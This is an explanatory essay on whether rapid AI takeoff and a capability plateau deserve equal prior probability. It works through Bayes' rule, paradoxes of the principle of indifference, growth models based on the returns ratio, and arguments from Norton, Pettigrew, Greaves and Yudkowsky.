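# Is It Defensible to Give Rapid AI Takeoff and a Capability Plateau Equal Prior Weight?

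## What the question asks

Rapid takeoff and capability plateau are two hypotheses about what happens once artificial intelligence (AI) systems match people at AI research. In a rapid takeoff, progress speeds up so much that years of progress at the recent rate take only months. In a capability plateau, AI levels off at or not far above the human level and stays there for a long time. Both hypotheses have serious advocates, and nobody has seen either come true. Some people conclude that the two deserve equal probability until better evidence arrives.

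Whether that conclusion holds depends partly on facts about AI and partly on general probability theory. The probability theory comes first because the rest depends on it.

### Credence, priors and Bayes' rule

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most Bayesian philosophers accept. The first is that credences must add up to 1 across a partition, which is a set of options that exclude one another and together cover every possibility. The second governs how credences change when evidence comes in. A prior is the credence a person holds before taking in a given body of evidence, so a credence based on earlier evidence can serve as the prior when new evidence arrives.

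The rule for change, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds. Odds compare two credences: 0.2 against 0.8 makes odds of 1 to 4. In the version that the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives for comparing two hypotheses,

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

where the posterior odds are the odds after the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

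*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. A patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones tests positive. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is therefore 90 to 30, or 3, so the odds of sickness rise from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a credence of about 43%. Equivalently, in a group of 100 such people, 18 of the 20 sick people and 24 of the 80 healthy people test positive, so 18 of the 42 people who test positive are sick.

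Suppose instead that the doctor never looked up how common the illness is, and reasoned that the patient is either sick or healthy, so the odds must start at 1 to 1. The same positive result would then leave odds of 3 to 1, a credence of 75%. The test result was the same in both cases, so the change from "probably healthy" to "probably sick" came entirely from the prior. Starting at even odds amounted to assuming that half the population was ill. Even odds are still attractive because multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio and the evidence seems to decide everything.

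### From Good's argument to the two hypotheses

The idea of runaway AI progress goes back to the early computer scientist I. J. Good, whose 1965 statement Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Ord points out that this process implicitly repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and each better at designing machines than its maker.

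The process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term very broadly, including for cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. This broad usage is useful because it shows how much the two sides share. Good's argument gives a reason to expect this to happen at least once, but it doesn't establish how large each improvement will be or how long each will take. Someone who believes in a plateau can accept that machines will design better machines, but expect the first improvement to be small and each later one to be smaller.

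*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in its current form. AI systems that can do research act as extra researchers, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as one that compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less, which is also the threshold for rapid takeoff. It concentrates on software because a better program can be used in further research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, on a fixed stock of computing hardware.

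Chan and colleagues also list factors that work against acceleration. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time, such as training runs that can last three months or more. Depending on how these factors compare with the ones that speed progress up, progress after full automation could fade, hold its pace or accelerate.

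People use "takeoff" to mean different things, which affects the probabilities they give. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff* describes a fast takeoff as a dramatic rise over days or even hours, and counts improvement over months or years as slow. Two people could therefore give very different probabilities for a fast takeoff only because they define "fast" differently. The chapter also separates the speed of a takeoff from timelines, meaning how long until advanced AI arrives. Both hypotheses here are conditional on AI matching people at AI research, so someone who thinks that point is decades away can still hold a view on what would follow it.

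AI capability also has no agreed unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Counting in "years of progress" partly avoids this problem, because it measures how long the same gains would have taken at the old pace, whatever the unit. There is no similar method for a plateau. A system that scores 100% on a test has stopped improving on that test, but it may still be improving at everything else.

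### The case for equal weight

The equal-weight argument starts from the premise that nobody has observed AI progress in a world where AI systems do the whole job of AI research as well as people do. The premise has to be this specific because AI already outperforms people in some fields. Any forecast about that world extrapolates beyond what anyone has measured. People who expect a takeoff extrapolate from a feedback loop, while people who expect a plateau extrapolate from the S-shaped curve, fast growth followed by levelling off, that many compounding processes follow. Neither group has a track record, because there has been no earlier period of this kind on which to score its forecasts. Anyone who favours one hypothesis must therefore be relying on something other than observation, perhaps temperament or a model whose assumptions already contain the answer. Favouring either hypothesis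 is arbitrary, and only equal credence avoids this.

Experts' views lend this some support. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus among them on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced capabilities or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups also made different assumptions about how AI research works, so Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not be enough to settle the dispute.

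Ord reaches a related conclusion mathematically. Without strong assumptions about the form of the feedback, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out, though Ord still counts them as limited evidence. If well-informed people disagree this deeply, and upcoming data may not change their minds, an outsider with no stake in either camp seems to have little reason to favor either side.

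### Three readings of "equal weight"

People who recommend equal weight can mean quite different things by it, and an argument for one meaning does little for the others.

On the *ignorance reading*, takeoff and plateau get equal odds because we know nothing that favours either. This relies on the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence gives no reason to choose between them. The principle is controversial, partly because it yields different answers when the same possibilities are divided up differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objective Bayesians hold that freedom from bias requires something like indifference, while subjective Bayesians permit any prior whose credences are coherent. So "defensible" can mean weakly that a prior is permissible, or strongly that the alternatives are unjustified. For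 a subjective Bayesian, a fifty-fifty prior is defensible in the weak sense, but so is ninety-ten. The equal-weight argument makes the stronger claim, that favouring either side is arbitrary.

On the *evidence reading*, someone has looked at growth models, the history of research and measurements of AI, and concluded that they roughly cancel out. The fifty-fifty is then a posterior relative to that material, so its holder cannot count the material again. It is also a factual claim that could be wrong. The patient in the medical example would end up at even odds only if the test favoured sickness by a factor of 4. It favours sickness by a factor of 3, so even odds would be wrong there, even if offered out of open-mindedness.

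On the *planning reading*, equal weight means equal attention and involves no probabilities. For example, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers British policymakers five scenarios, grouped by whether AI progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. It presents them as tools for testing policies, "not predictions", and leaves estimates of likelihood outside its scope. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They judged the evidence too weak to discount any of them and assigned no probabilities. Their stall happens at about today's level of capability, so it differs from a plateau after AI has matched people at AI research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* comes closest to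 the pair in question, because one of its axes runs from rapid growth driven by automated research to a plateau.

Giving two scenarios equal attention can be sensible even when their probabilities are far apart. Hospitals keep backup generators although the mains supply works nearly every day. Dividing probability equally among the scenarios in a set, however, gives inconsistent results. Takeoff is one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios and one of its three groups of scenarios. It is also one of the OECD's four scenarios, where it appears as accelerating progress. Its probability would therefore be 20%, 33% or 25%, depending on the grouping used, even though the available knowledge is the same.

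### Trajectories that the pair leaves out or counts twice

Rapid takeoff and a capability plateau do not partition the future the way "sick" and "healthy" partition patients. Every patient is one or the other and none is both, so even odds between those two at least make arithmetical sense.

A rapid takeoff and a capability plateau can both happen. Growth will meet a ceiling somewhere. Some models of AI progress have capability rising to infinity at a definite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this in reality. In Ord's sketch of an explosion, growth speeds up as machines take over the research and each round of improvement gets shorter, then continues for a while at a steady but much faster rate, and finally flattens out. The ceiling might be the physical limits of computing, the best that any neural network can do, a lack of training data for some skills, or a weakness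 in the AI that started the process. These limits could lie at very different levels of capability. If AI reaches a low one first, years of progress might arrive in months and then stop not far above human level, which would be both a takeoff and a plateau. If the ceiling is very high, growth still flattens out, but so far above human level that only the takeoff hypothesis is true. A long plateau could also come first and eventually give way to a takeoff.

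Both hypotheses can also be false. Most simply, progress could continue at its present pace, with AI researchers replacing human ones and only offsetting the growing difficulty of the work. There could also be a single, lasting speed-up of modest size. Ord notes that a permanent tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the basic shape of the curve. That is fast enough to count as a rapid takeoff, but a permanent doubling of the pace is neither a rapid takeoff nor a plateau. The threshold for a rapid takeoff lies somewhere between the two, and its exact position is a matter of convention.

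The last possibility is that growth keeps slowing but never stops. In one of the growth patterns Ord tabulates, capability rises with the square root of time. Reaching twice a given level then takes four times as long as reaching the level itself, but capability eventually passes every level. An observer might struggle to tell this pattern from a plateau over a decade or two, though the difference could be large over a century.

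| Trajectory | What happens after AI matches people at AI research | Rapid takeoff? | Capability plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High takeoff | Years of progress arrive in months; any ceiling lies far above the human level | Yes | No |
| Early plateau | Capability levels off at or near the human level with no steep rise first | No | Yes |
| Rise to a low ceiling | Years of progress arrive in months, then capability levels off not far above the human level | Yes | Yes |
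| Steady progress | The present pace continues | No | No |
| Modest lasting speed-up | The pace rises once, for instance doubling, and stays there | No | No |
| Endless slowing | Each year adds less than the one before, but growth never stops | No | No |

Anyone who puts exactly 0.5 on each hypothesis must give "neither" the same credence as "both". The credence that at least one is true is 0.5 plus 0.5, minus the credence in both, because adding the two halves counts the overlap twice. That leaves an amount equal to the overlap for "neither". Someone who gives 5% to a takeoff that ends in a nearby plateau therefore has only 5% left for steady progress, a modest speed-up and endless slowing combined. Someone who thinks the two hypotheses exclude each other has nothing left for these outcomes, and has ruled out the continuation of the present trend without looking at any evidence about it.

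Rapid takeoff and a capability plateau can have equal weight without each having a probability of one half. A person could assign 0.3 to each, with an overlap of 0.05, and leave 0.45 for trajectories that are neither. This is a much milder claim than fifty-fifty, but advocates of the argument from ignorance usually don't distinguish between the two claims.

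## The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

The ignorance reading of equal weight depends on the principle of indifference. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the share of favourable cases among the "equally possible" ones. He meant cases about which we are equally uncertain, as Norton notes in *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008). The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921.

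The principle gives the right answer for a die. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton attributes this to what we know about dice, rather than to our knowing nothing that favours any face. Manufacturers make dice as perfect cubes and players roll them vigorously, so each face is as likely as the next. This also explains why nobody gives a six a probability of one half, even though "six" and "not six" are two options, since those options are not physically alike in the way the six faces are.

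The principle had a more impressive success in the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon asked how often a needle dropped on a floor of parallel lines would cross one of them. If the lines are two needle lengths apart, and every distance and every angle is equally likely, the answer is 1/π, or about 32%. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, reports that experiments agree with this very well. But the principle doesn't specify that the probability should be spread evenly over the angle. Spreading it evenly over how far the needle reaches towards the next line gives 1/4 instead. The angle is the better choice because turning the floor shouldn't change the result, and only the angle version meets that condition. Buffon's answer therefore relied on a symmetry of real floors and throws.

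### Cubes, chords, and wine and water

Van Fraassen's standard example of the principle's failure is a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm depends on whether the principle is applied to length, area or volume. If every length is equally likely, the probability is 1/2. A cube with an edge shorter than 1 cm has faces with an area below 1 square centimetre, out of a maximum of 4, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is below 1 cubic centimetre, out of a maximum of 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

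The answers conflict because probability spread evenly over one description of the cubes is spread unevenly over another. An even spread over length gives half the probability to volumes between 0 and 1 cm³ and half to volumes between 1 and 8 cm³. Each cubic centimetre in the lower range therefore gets, on average, seven times as much probability as one in the upper range, which someone who thinks in volumes would see as a strong bias towards small cubes. An even spread over volume removes that bias, but it gives seven eighths of the probability to edges longer than 1 cm, which looks biased to someone who thinks in lengths.

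The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then draw a random chord, a straight line from one point on the circle's edge to another. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? There are three natural ways to calculate it:

- Fix one end of the chord and let the other fall anywhere on the circumference. The chord is longer if the second end lands on the third of the circumference opposite the first, so the answer is 1/3.
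- Let the chord's distance from the centre take any value up to the radius. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the answer is 1/2.
- Let the chord's midpoint fall anywhere in the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lands in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

The second method spreads the midpoints' distances from the centre evenly, so half of all midpoints fall in the inner circle, which makes up only a quarter of the area. Midpoints are therefore three times as dense there as in the outer ring.

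A defender of the principle might reply that one description is more natural than the others, perhaps because a machinist sets a length and not a volume. Norton answers with a puzzle about wine and water, adapted from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds a mixture in which the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over that range gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine, since the interval from 1 to 2 is two thirds of the range. The ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading probability evenly over that ratio instead gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine, and so only a 1/3 chance that there is more water. The two descriptions differ only in which liquid comes first, so any reason to prefer one is equally a reason to prefer the other, and neither can be the natural one.

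### The same problem in a forecast about AI

These puzzles can also arise for takeoff and plateau, even though they are two hypotheses and not points on a scale. In many growth models, whether AI progress accelerates depends on a continuous quantity called the returns ratio, or r, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. If r is 2, one doubling of research input makes the workforce four times as large. The next doubling of input requires twice as much work, so it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, the workforce becomes only 1.4 times as large, and the next doubling takes 1.4 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one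 before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Suppose we know only that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, a range from a published estimate. The probability of acceleration then depends on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed.

| Quantity with the even spread | Width of the full range | Width of the part where r is above 1 | Probability of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
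| r (software doublings per research doubling) | 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2 | 3.6 − 1 = 2.6 | 2.6 ÷ 3.2 = 81% |
| Logarithm of r | ln(3.6 ÷ 0.4) = 2.197 | ln(3.6 ÷ 1) = 1.281 | 1.281 ÷ 2.197 = 58% |
| 1/r (research doublings per software doubling) | 2.5 − 0.278 = 2.222 | 1 − 0.278 = 0.722 | 0.722 ÷ 2.222 = 33% |

The middle row is a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal multiplicative steps, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. All three choices are reasonable ways to think about research. Someone asking how much a given effort will yield thinks in terms of r, while someone budgeting for the next improvement thinks in terms of 1/r. From the same facts, the first would call acceleration likely and the second unlikely.

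None of the three gives even odds. An even spread over the cube root of 1/r comes close, at 49%, but nobody has a reason to think about research in terms of that quantity. The three disagree more when less is known about r. If r could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10, the probabilities would be 91%, 50% and 9%. The log-uniform answer is 50% only because 10 is ten times 1 and 0.1 is one tenth of it.

These are probabilities of acceleration, and an r above 1 does not by itself mean a rapid takeoff. If r is 1.05, research input must double 20 times, or grow about a millionfold, before the time per doubling falls by half. As the easier ideas run out, r could also drop below 1. An r below 1 does not necessarily mean a plateau either, because in the simple model, software efficiency at r = 0.5 rises linearly and never levels off. Agreeing on the probability that r is above 1 would therefore not determine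 the probabilities of takeoff and plateau.

### Counting trajectories instead

Listing trajectories and giving each the same probability avoids continuous quantities, but Keynes showed that lists have the same problem. Suppose a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Equal credence gives France 1/3. If we count Ireland and Great Britain together as the British Isles, there are two options and France gets 1/2.

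The list of possible AI trajectories can be divided in more ways. Takeoff and a plateau can both happen, so the shares in the next table can add up to more than 100%.

| Options given equal probability | Rapid takeoff | Capability plateau | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff; plateau | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Takeoff only; plateau only; both; neither | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The same, with "neither" split into steady progress, a modest lasting speed-up and endless slowing | 33% | 33% | 50% |
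| The same six, with "plateau only" split by cause into too little data, too little computing power and a limit of neural networks | 25% | 50% | 38% |

Splitting "neither" into more trajectories lowers the share of each original hypothesis but keeps takeoff and plateau equal. Even the milder claim that the two deserve equal shares, though not a half each, depends on how the possibilities are divided. In the last row, the plateau is twice as probable as the takeoff only because someone distinguished three ways in which it could come about. Dividing takeoffs by cause would shift the balance toward takeoff.

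### Repairs based on symmetry

The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by looking for changes that leave a problem essentially the same, and requiring the prior to stay the same too. In Bertrand's problem, Jaynes imagined straws thrown from a distance onto a circle. Moving the circle slightly or making it smaller shouldn't affect the answer, and 1/2 is the only answer that meets this requirement. But the method works only if we specify how the chord is chosen. If someone throws a dart to choose the chord's midpoint, the same kind of requirement leads to 1/4.

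For a positive quantity with an arbitrary unit, such as a length, the relevant change is a switch of units, and only the log-uniform prior is unchanged by it. Van Fraassen checks this on the cubes. If edges run from 1 to 3 cm, the probability of an edge below 2 cm is log 2 ÷ log 3, or 63%. Calculating with areas gives the same result. Likewise, a log-uniform prior gives 58% whether it is placed on r or on 1/r. This is progress, and it might suggest that 58% is the correct answer under ignorance.

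This repair has two problems. The argument from units doesn't apply to r, because r is a ratio of doublings and has no unit. Tripling every value of r would change the problem itself, because it would push many values past 1, where progress starts to accelerate. The second problem appears in an example from the philosopher Peter Milne, which van Fraassen describes. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. A log-uniform prior on water's share of the total gives a 27% probability that the glass is at least half water, while a log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water gives 50%. The repair works when the descriptions are related only by multiplication and powers, and it fails when the relation also involves addition.

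The returns ratio has this flaw. The time per doubling changes by a factor of 2^(1 − r), which is also positive and is arguably what a forecaster cares about most. A log-uniform prior on that factor is equivalent to a uniform prior on r, so it gives 81%. The repaired principle therefore gives both 58% and 81%.

Norton argues that the trouble is general, because the more ignorant we are, the more symmetries we have to respect. If we know only that some quantity x lies between 0 and 1, replacing x with 1 − x changes nothing we know, so x should be as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. A more complicated replacement, which also swaps the ends of the range and undoes itself when repeated, makes x as likely to fall below about 0.29 as above it. Respecting both symmetries means giving zero probability to values between 0.29 and 0.5, and a family of such replacements does the same for the rest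 of the range. Norton points out that Jaynes admitted in 1973 that the wine and water problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution fits every symmetry. Jaynes's final book does not include this admission.

Jaynes also promoted the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out probability distribution (the one with the highest entropy) that fits the known facts. The principle is useful when some facts are known, such as an average. Without any, it gives equal probability to every item on a finite list, so the result still depends on the choice of list. For a continuous quantity, it requires a baseline that defines "evenly spread", and a baseline that is even in r, its logarithm or 1/r gives 81%, 58% or 33% again.

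Keynes's solution was to forbid applying the principle to two lists when one is a finer or coarser version of the other. People often take this to mean that only the finest list counts. This reading works for a die, where a face doesn't divide into smaller outcomes that matter to the game, but it fails for AI trajectories, because anyone can divide a takeoff further by its date, speed or ceiling. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of a single-coloured book about to come off a shelf. The probability that it is red depends on the number of possible colours, and it's unclear whether turquoise counts as a separate colour or as a kind of blue or green.

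### Pettigrew's argument from accuracy

Richard Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* defends indifference without appealing to symmetry. It argues that people who have no evidence and depart from equal credences risk more inaccuracy than they need to. Suppose exactly one of two options is true, and inaccuracy is measured by squared error, a common choice. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total error of 0.5 whichever option is true, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have an error of 0.18 if the favoured option is true, but 0.98 if it is false.

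The argument also assumes that the worst case is what matters. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) identifies this assumption as Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone willing to risk a larger error for a chance of a smaller one can reject Maximin. The argument also starts from a list of possibilities. It assigns a half to each if the list has two and a sixth to each if it has six, so it can't be used to decide which list to start from.

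Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, raises the more damaging objection that credences set this way make it impossible to learn from experience. For example, three coin tosses can turn out in eight ways, and equal credence gives each a probability of 1/8. After two heads, only heads-heads-heads and heads-heads-tails remain, and they are still equally probable. The third toss therefore has a 50% chance of heads, and the same would be true of the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. A forecaster who spread credence equally over every possible year-by-year history of AI would likewise learn nothing about next year from the years before, which defeats the purpose of a fifty-fifty prior meant to hold only until better evidence arrives.

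Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer claims that rationality requires uniform priors of this kind, but accepts that they must be permitted despite their consequences for learning. On this view, an even split between takeoff and plateau is defensible, but so are many uneven splits.

### Whether ignorance is a probability at all

Norton instead defends the principle of indifference and argues that the mistake is to assume that complete ignorance must be represented by a probability distribution. Suppose we are waiting for a coded message that says either "sea" or "not sea", and then learn that the sender used a different code book, in which each code means the opposite of what we thought. If we are completely ignorant, this should make no difference, so we must believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree. Norton extends the argument to every statement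 that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false, and concludes that complete ignorance means believing all of them to the same degree.

"Takeoff", "takeoff followed by a nearby plateau" and "takeoff without a nearby plateau" are each supposed to get a probability of one half, but they can't all have it, because the last two would add up to a probability of 1 for takeoff. Norton holds that we can properly assign equal probabilities only when we know enough to pick the right list of options. Giving takeoff and plateau equal probability is therefore a substantial claim about AI that needs support.

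The drawback of Norton's proposal is that a statement of ignorance doesn't provide the numbers Bayes' rule needs. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, suggests a compromise that represents ignorance with a set of probability functions. This mostly agrees with Norton and stays close to Bayesian methods, though it means revising or dropping the requirement that a statement and its negation be treated alike. Nobody is completely ignorant about AI, so Norton's argument works better as an objection to calling fifty-fifty neutral than as a description of what anyone should believe.

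The philosopher Roger White defends the principle within ordinary probability theory, arguing that people misapply it. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* distinguishes two versions of the principle. White and Keynes hold that propositions deserve equal credence if the evidence bears on them symmetrically. Pettigrew's original principle added that without evidence, every possibility is symmetrical with every other. White's defence depends on rejecting that addition.

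Keynes's example shows how the defence works. Suppose we have no more reason to believe that the man is from France than from the British Isles, and no more reason to believe that he is from France than from Ireland. It seems to follow that we have no more reason to believe "Ireland or Great Britain" than to believe "Ireland". This is absurd, because the first statement is true whenever the second is, and may be true when the second is false. The absurdity arises before anyone has assigned a probability, so White blames the claims of symmetry and not the principle. Norton, however, accepts the conclusion as a correct account of complete ignorance.

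*Impermissive Bayesianism* contends that White's argument fails. If the argument succeeds, it saves the principle of indifference by greatly reducing the number of cases the principle covers. Applying the principle would require showing that the evidence is symmetrical between the two hypotheses, not just knowing of no reason to prefer either.

### Mirror-image reasons and different reasons

Greaves gives a practical way to test for that symmetry when discussing whether anyone can know which actions have better consequences. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and one of those children might become a murderous dictator. But failing to help could also lead to a dictator, through exactly parallel steps. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Each reason on one side has an exact counterpart on the other, so equal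 credence is right, even though nobody has found a fully general principle that explains why.

In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are reasons to expect one action to have better long-run effects, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. The two sets of arguments rest on different considerations and are not symmetrical. Greaves concludes that no plausible principle requires equal credence merely because the arguments on both sides are inconclusive.

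Takeoff and plateau are like the bednet example because the arguments for the two outcomes aren't interchangeable. The main argument for a takeoff is that AI researchers would build better AI researchers. The main arguments for a plateau are that good ideas get harder to find and that growing processes tend to meet limits. Replacing "takeoff" with "plateau" in the first argument gives the implausible claim that AI systems will level off because they get better at improving themselves.

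Someone could reply that the two hypotheses are alike in broad terms, since each has serious advocates, some evidence and no track record. Greaves considers this kind of reply and answers that the symmetry disappears on closer inspection. The reply also fails because inconclusive arguments can't always call for a credence of one half. The arguments about whether r is above 1 are inconclusive, and so are those about whether it is above 2. If both statements got one half, no probability would be left for values between 1 and 2.

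*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction breaks down and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves allows. That wouldn't help the case for equal weight, because it casts doubt on indifference even where Greaves accepts it. Greaves mentions the subjective Bayesian reply that people in complex cases should settle on some credence or other, which permits fifty-fifty but doesn't require it.

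Indifference does have a legitimate use in the question about AI. Suppose a researcher estimates r from noisy data and has no reason to think the estimate is too high rather than too low. It is then reasonable to think the true value equally likely to lie above or below the estimate. This judgement also holds if the quantity is described as 1/r, because r is above the estimate exactly when 1/r is below the reciprocal of the estimate. But it divides the probability evenly at the estimate, not at 1. r would be more likely than not to be above 1 if the estimate were 1.3, and below 1 if it were 0.8.

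## Arguments about symmetry made without data

Equal credence in takeoff and plateau requires equally strong reasons for each. Several writers have tried to compare those reasons by thinking about self-improvement in general, without measuring anything. Some of their arguments imply that takeoff and plateau are the only likely outcomes, while others favour one of the two.

### Flatline or blow up

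Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, presented rapid takeoff and a plateau as a pair in a series of 2008 blog posts. *Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, y = m × t, where m is the yearly payment and t is the time in years. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = m × y, where m is now the interest rate, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky argues that history resembles the first case because human brains stayed roughly constant while knowledge accumulated. He argues that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would use the results of its progress to improve the thinking that produced them, much as the bond owner reinvests the interest.

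Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up". Steady progress would require improvements to get harder to find at exactly the rate at which the AI gets better at finding them, a condition he calls the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of neutrons stays constant only if each one leads to exactly one new neutron on average. If the average is 0.9994, about one four-hundredth of the original number remains after 10,000 generations, and if it is 1.0006, there are about 400 times as many as at the start.

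This is a reason to expect two clusters of outcomes with little between them, but not to give the clusters equal probability. Someone who knows only that the neutron ratio isn't exactly 1 can say the neutrons will either multiply or die out. How likely they are to multiply depends on how likely the ratio is to be above 1, and estimating that requires some knowledge of uranium.

Yudkowsky did not regard rapid takeoff and a plateau as equally likely. He discussed two programs that improved themselves and then flatlined. A compiler, which translates code into a form computers can run, can rewrite itself once to become perhaps 50% faster, but never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program, modified its own rules of thumb for a while before it stopped making progress. Yudkowsky attributed both flatlines to the programs' weakness compared with their human designers, and expected a stronger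 system to keep improving. His main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. Yudkowsky inferred that evolution did not hit diminishing returns in improving brains up to the human level.

Phil Goetz, who commented on the posts, objected that this inference assumes evolution reliably produces more intelligent creatures. Conditions may have favoured intelligence only for a while, and a species able to ask the question would exist only where conditions had favoured intelligence.

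A flatline in Yudkowsky's sense also differs from a capability plateau. *Hard Takeoff*, his next post on the subject, counts an AI as flatlined if it needs fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind, even if it has hit no ceiling. The compiler and EURISKO did stop improving, but far below the human level. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to improve itself to the level of a very smart person and then stop. Since both hypotheses here assume that AI has already matched people at AI research, his reasoning favours takeoff over plateau by a wide margin. Citing "flatline or blow up" in support of even odds leaves out this part of his argument.

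Goetz's main objection was that the keyhole seems narrow only if the process has no negative feedback, a mechanism that resists change more strongly the further it goes. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room near 20 degrees with a strong heater or a weak one, so nobody has to match the heater exactly to the heat the room loses. Similarly, AI progress could stay moderate if obstacles grew with capability. Yudkowsky suggested that in the human economy this feedback comes from governments and bureaucracies with poor incentives, which an AI wouldn't have. Goetz replied that societies, governments and AIs all grow to the limit of the complexity they can handle, so their problems grow with them.

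Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that m can take any value in Yudkowsky's equation. A quantity doubles in 14 years at 5% annual growth and in one year at 100%, and no special value separates slow from fast. The model based on the returns ratio r also has a middle ground between a flatline and an explosion, since improvement is linear at r = 0.5. Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

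In that model, growth stays nearly exponential only if r falls in a narrow range around 1. If r is between 0.9 and 1.1, the time per doubling changes by no more than a factor of two over ten doublings, which together improve the software about a thousandfold. Most observers would call that steady. If r is spread evenly between 0.4 and 3.6, the probability that it falls in this range is about 6%. Yudkowsky was right that such steady growth would take some luck, but much of the range below 0.9 produces slow progress rather than a plateau.

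### Antipredictions and the scale of time

Yudkowsky also wrote that nobody can calculate the course of a takeoff. Goetz asked how anyone could then rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that the size of a target is easier to estimate than the path of whatever might hit it. Astronomers may not know exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go, but they can estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit Earth.

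*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, which Yudkowsky published later that month, turns this answer into a general method. In its example, a reporter asks a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery, and he replies, "Fifty-fifty, either I win or I don't." The man applied the principle of indifference to two options, winning and not winning, when he should have applied it to the possible combinations of balls, of which one wins and millions lose. Someone who tells him he won't win is making what Yudkowsky calls an antiprediction. The claim sounds bold only because the man has paid so much attention to a tiny part of the possibilities. Another of Yudkowsky's examples is that aliens won't have a sense of humour.

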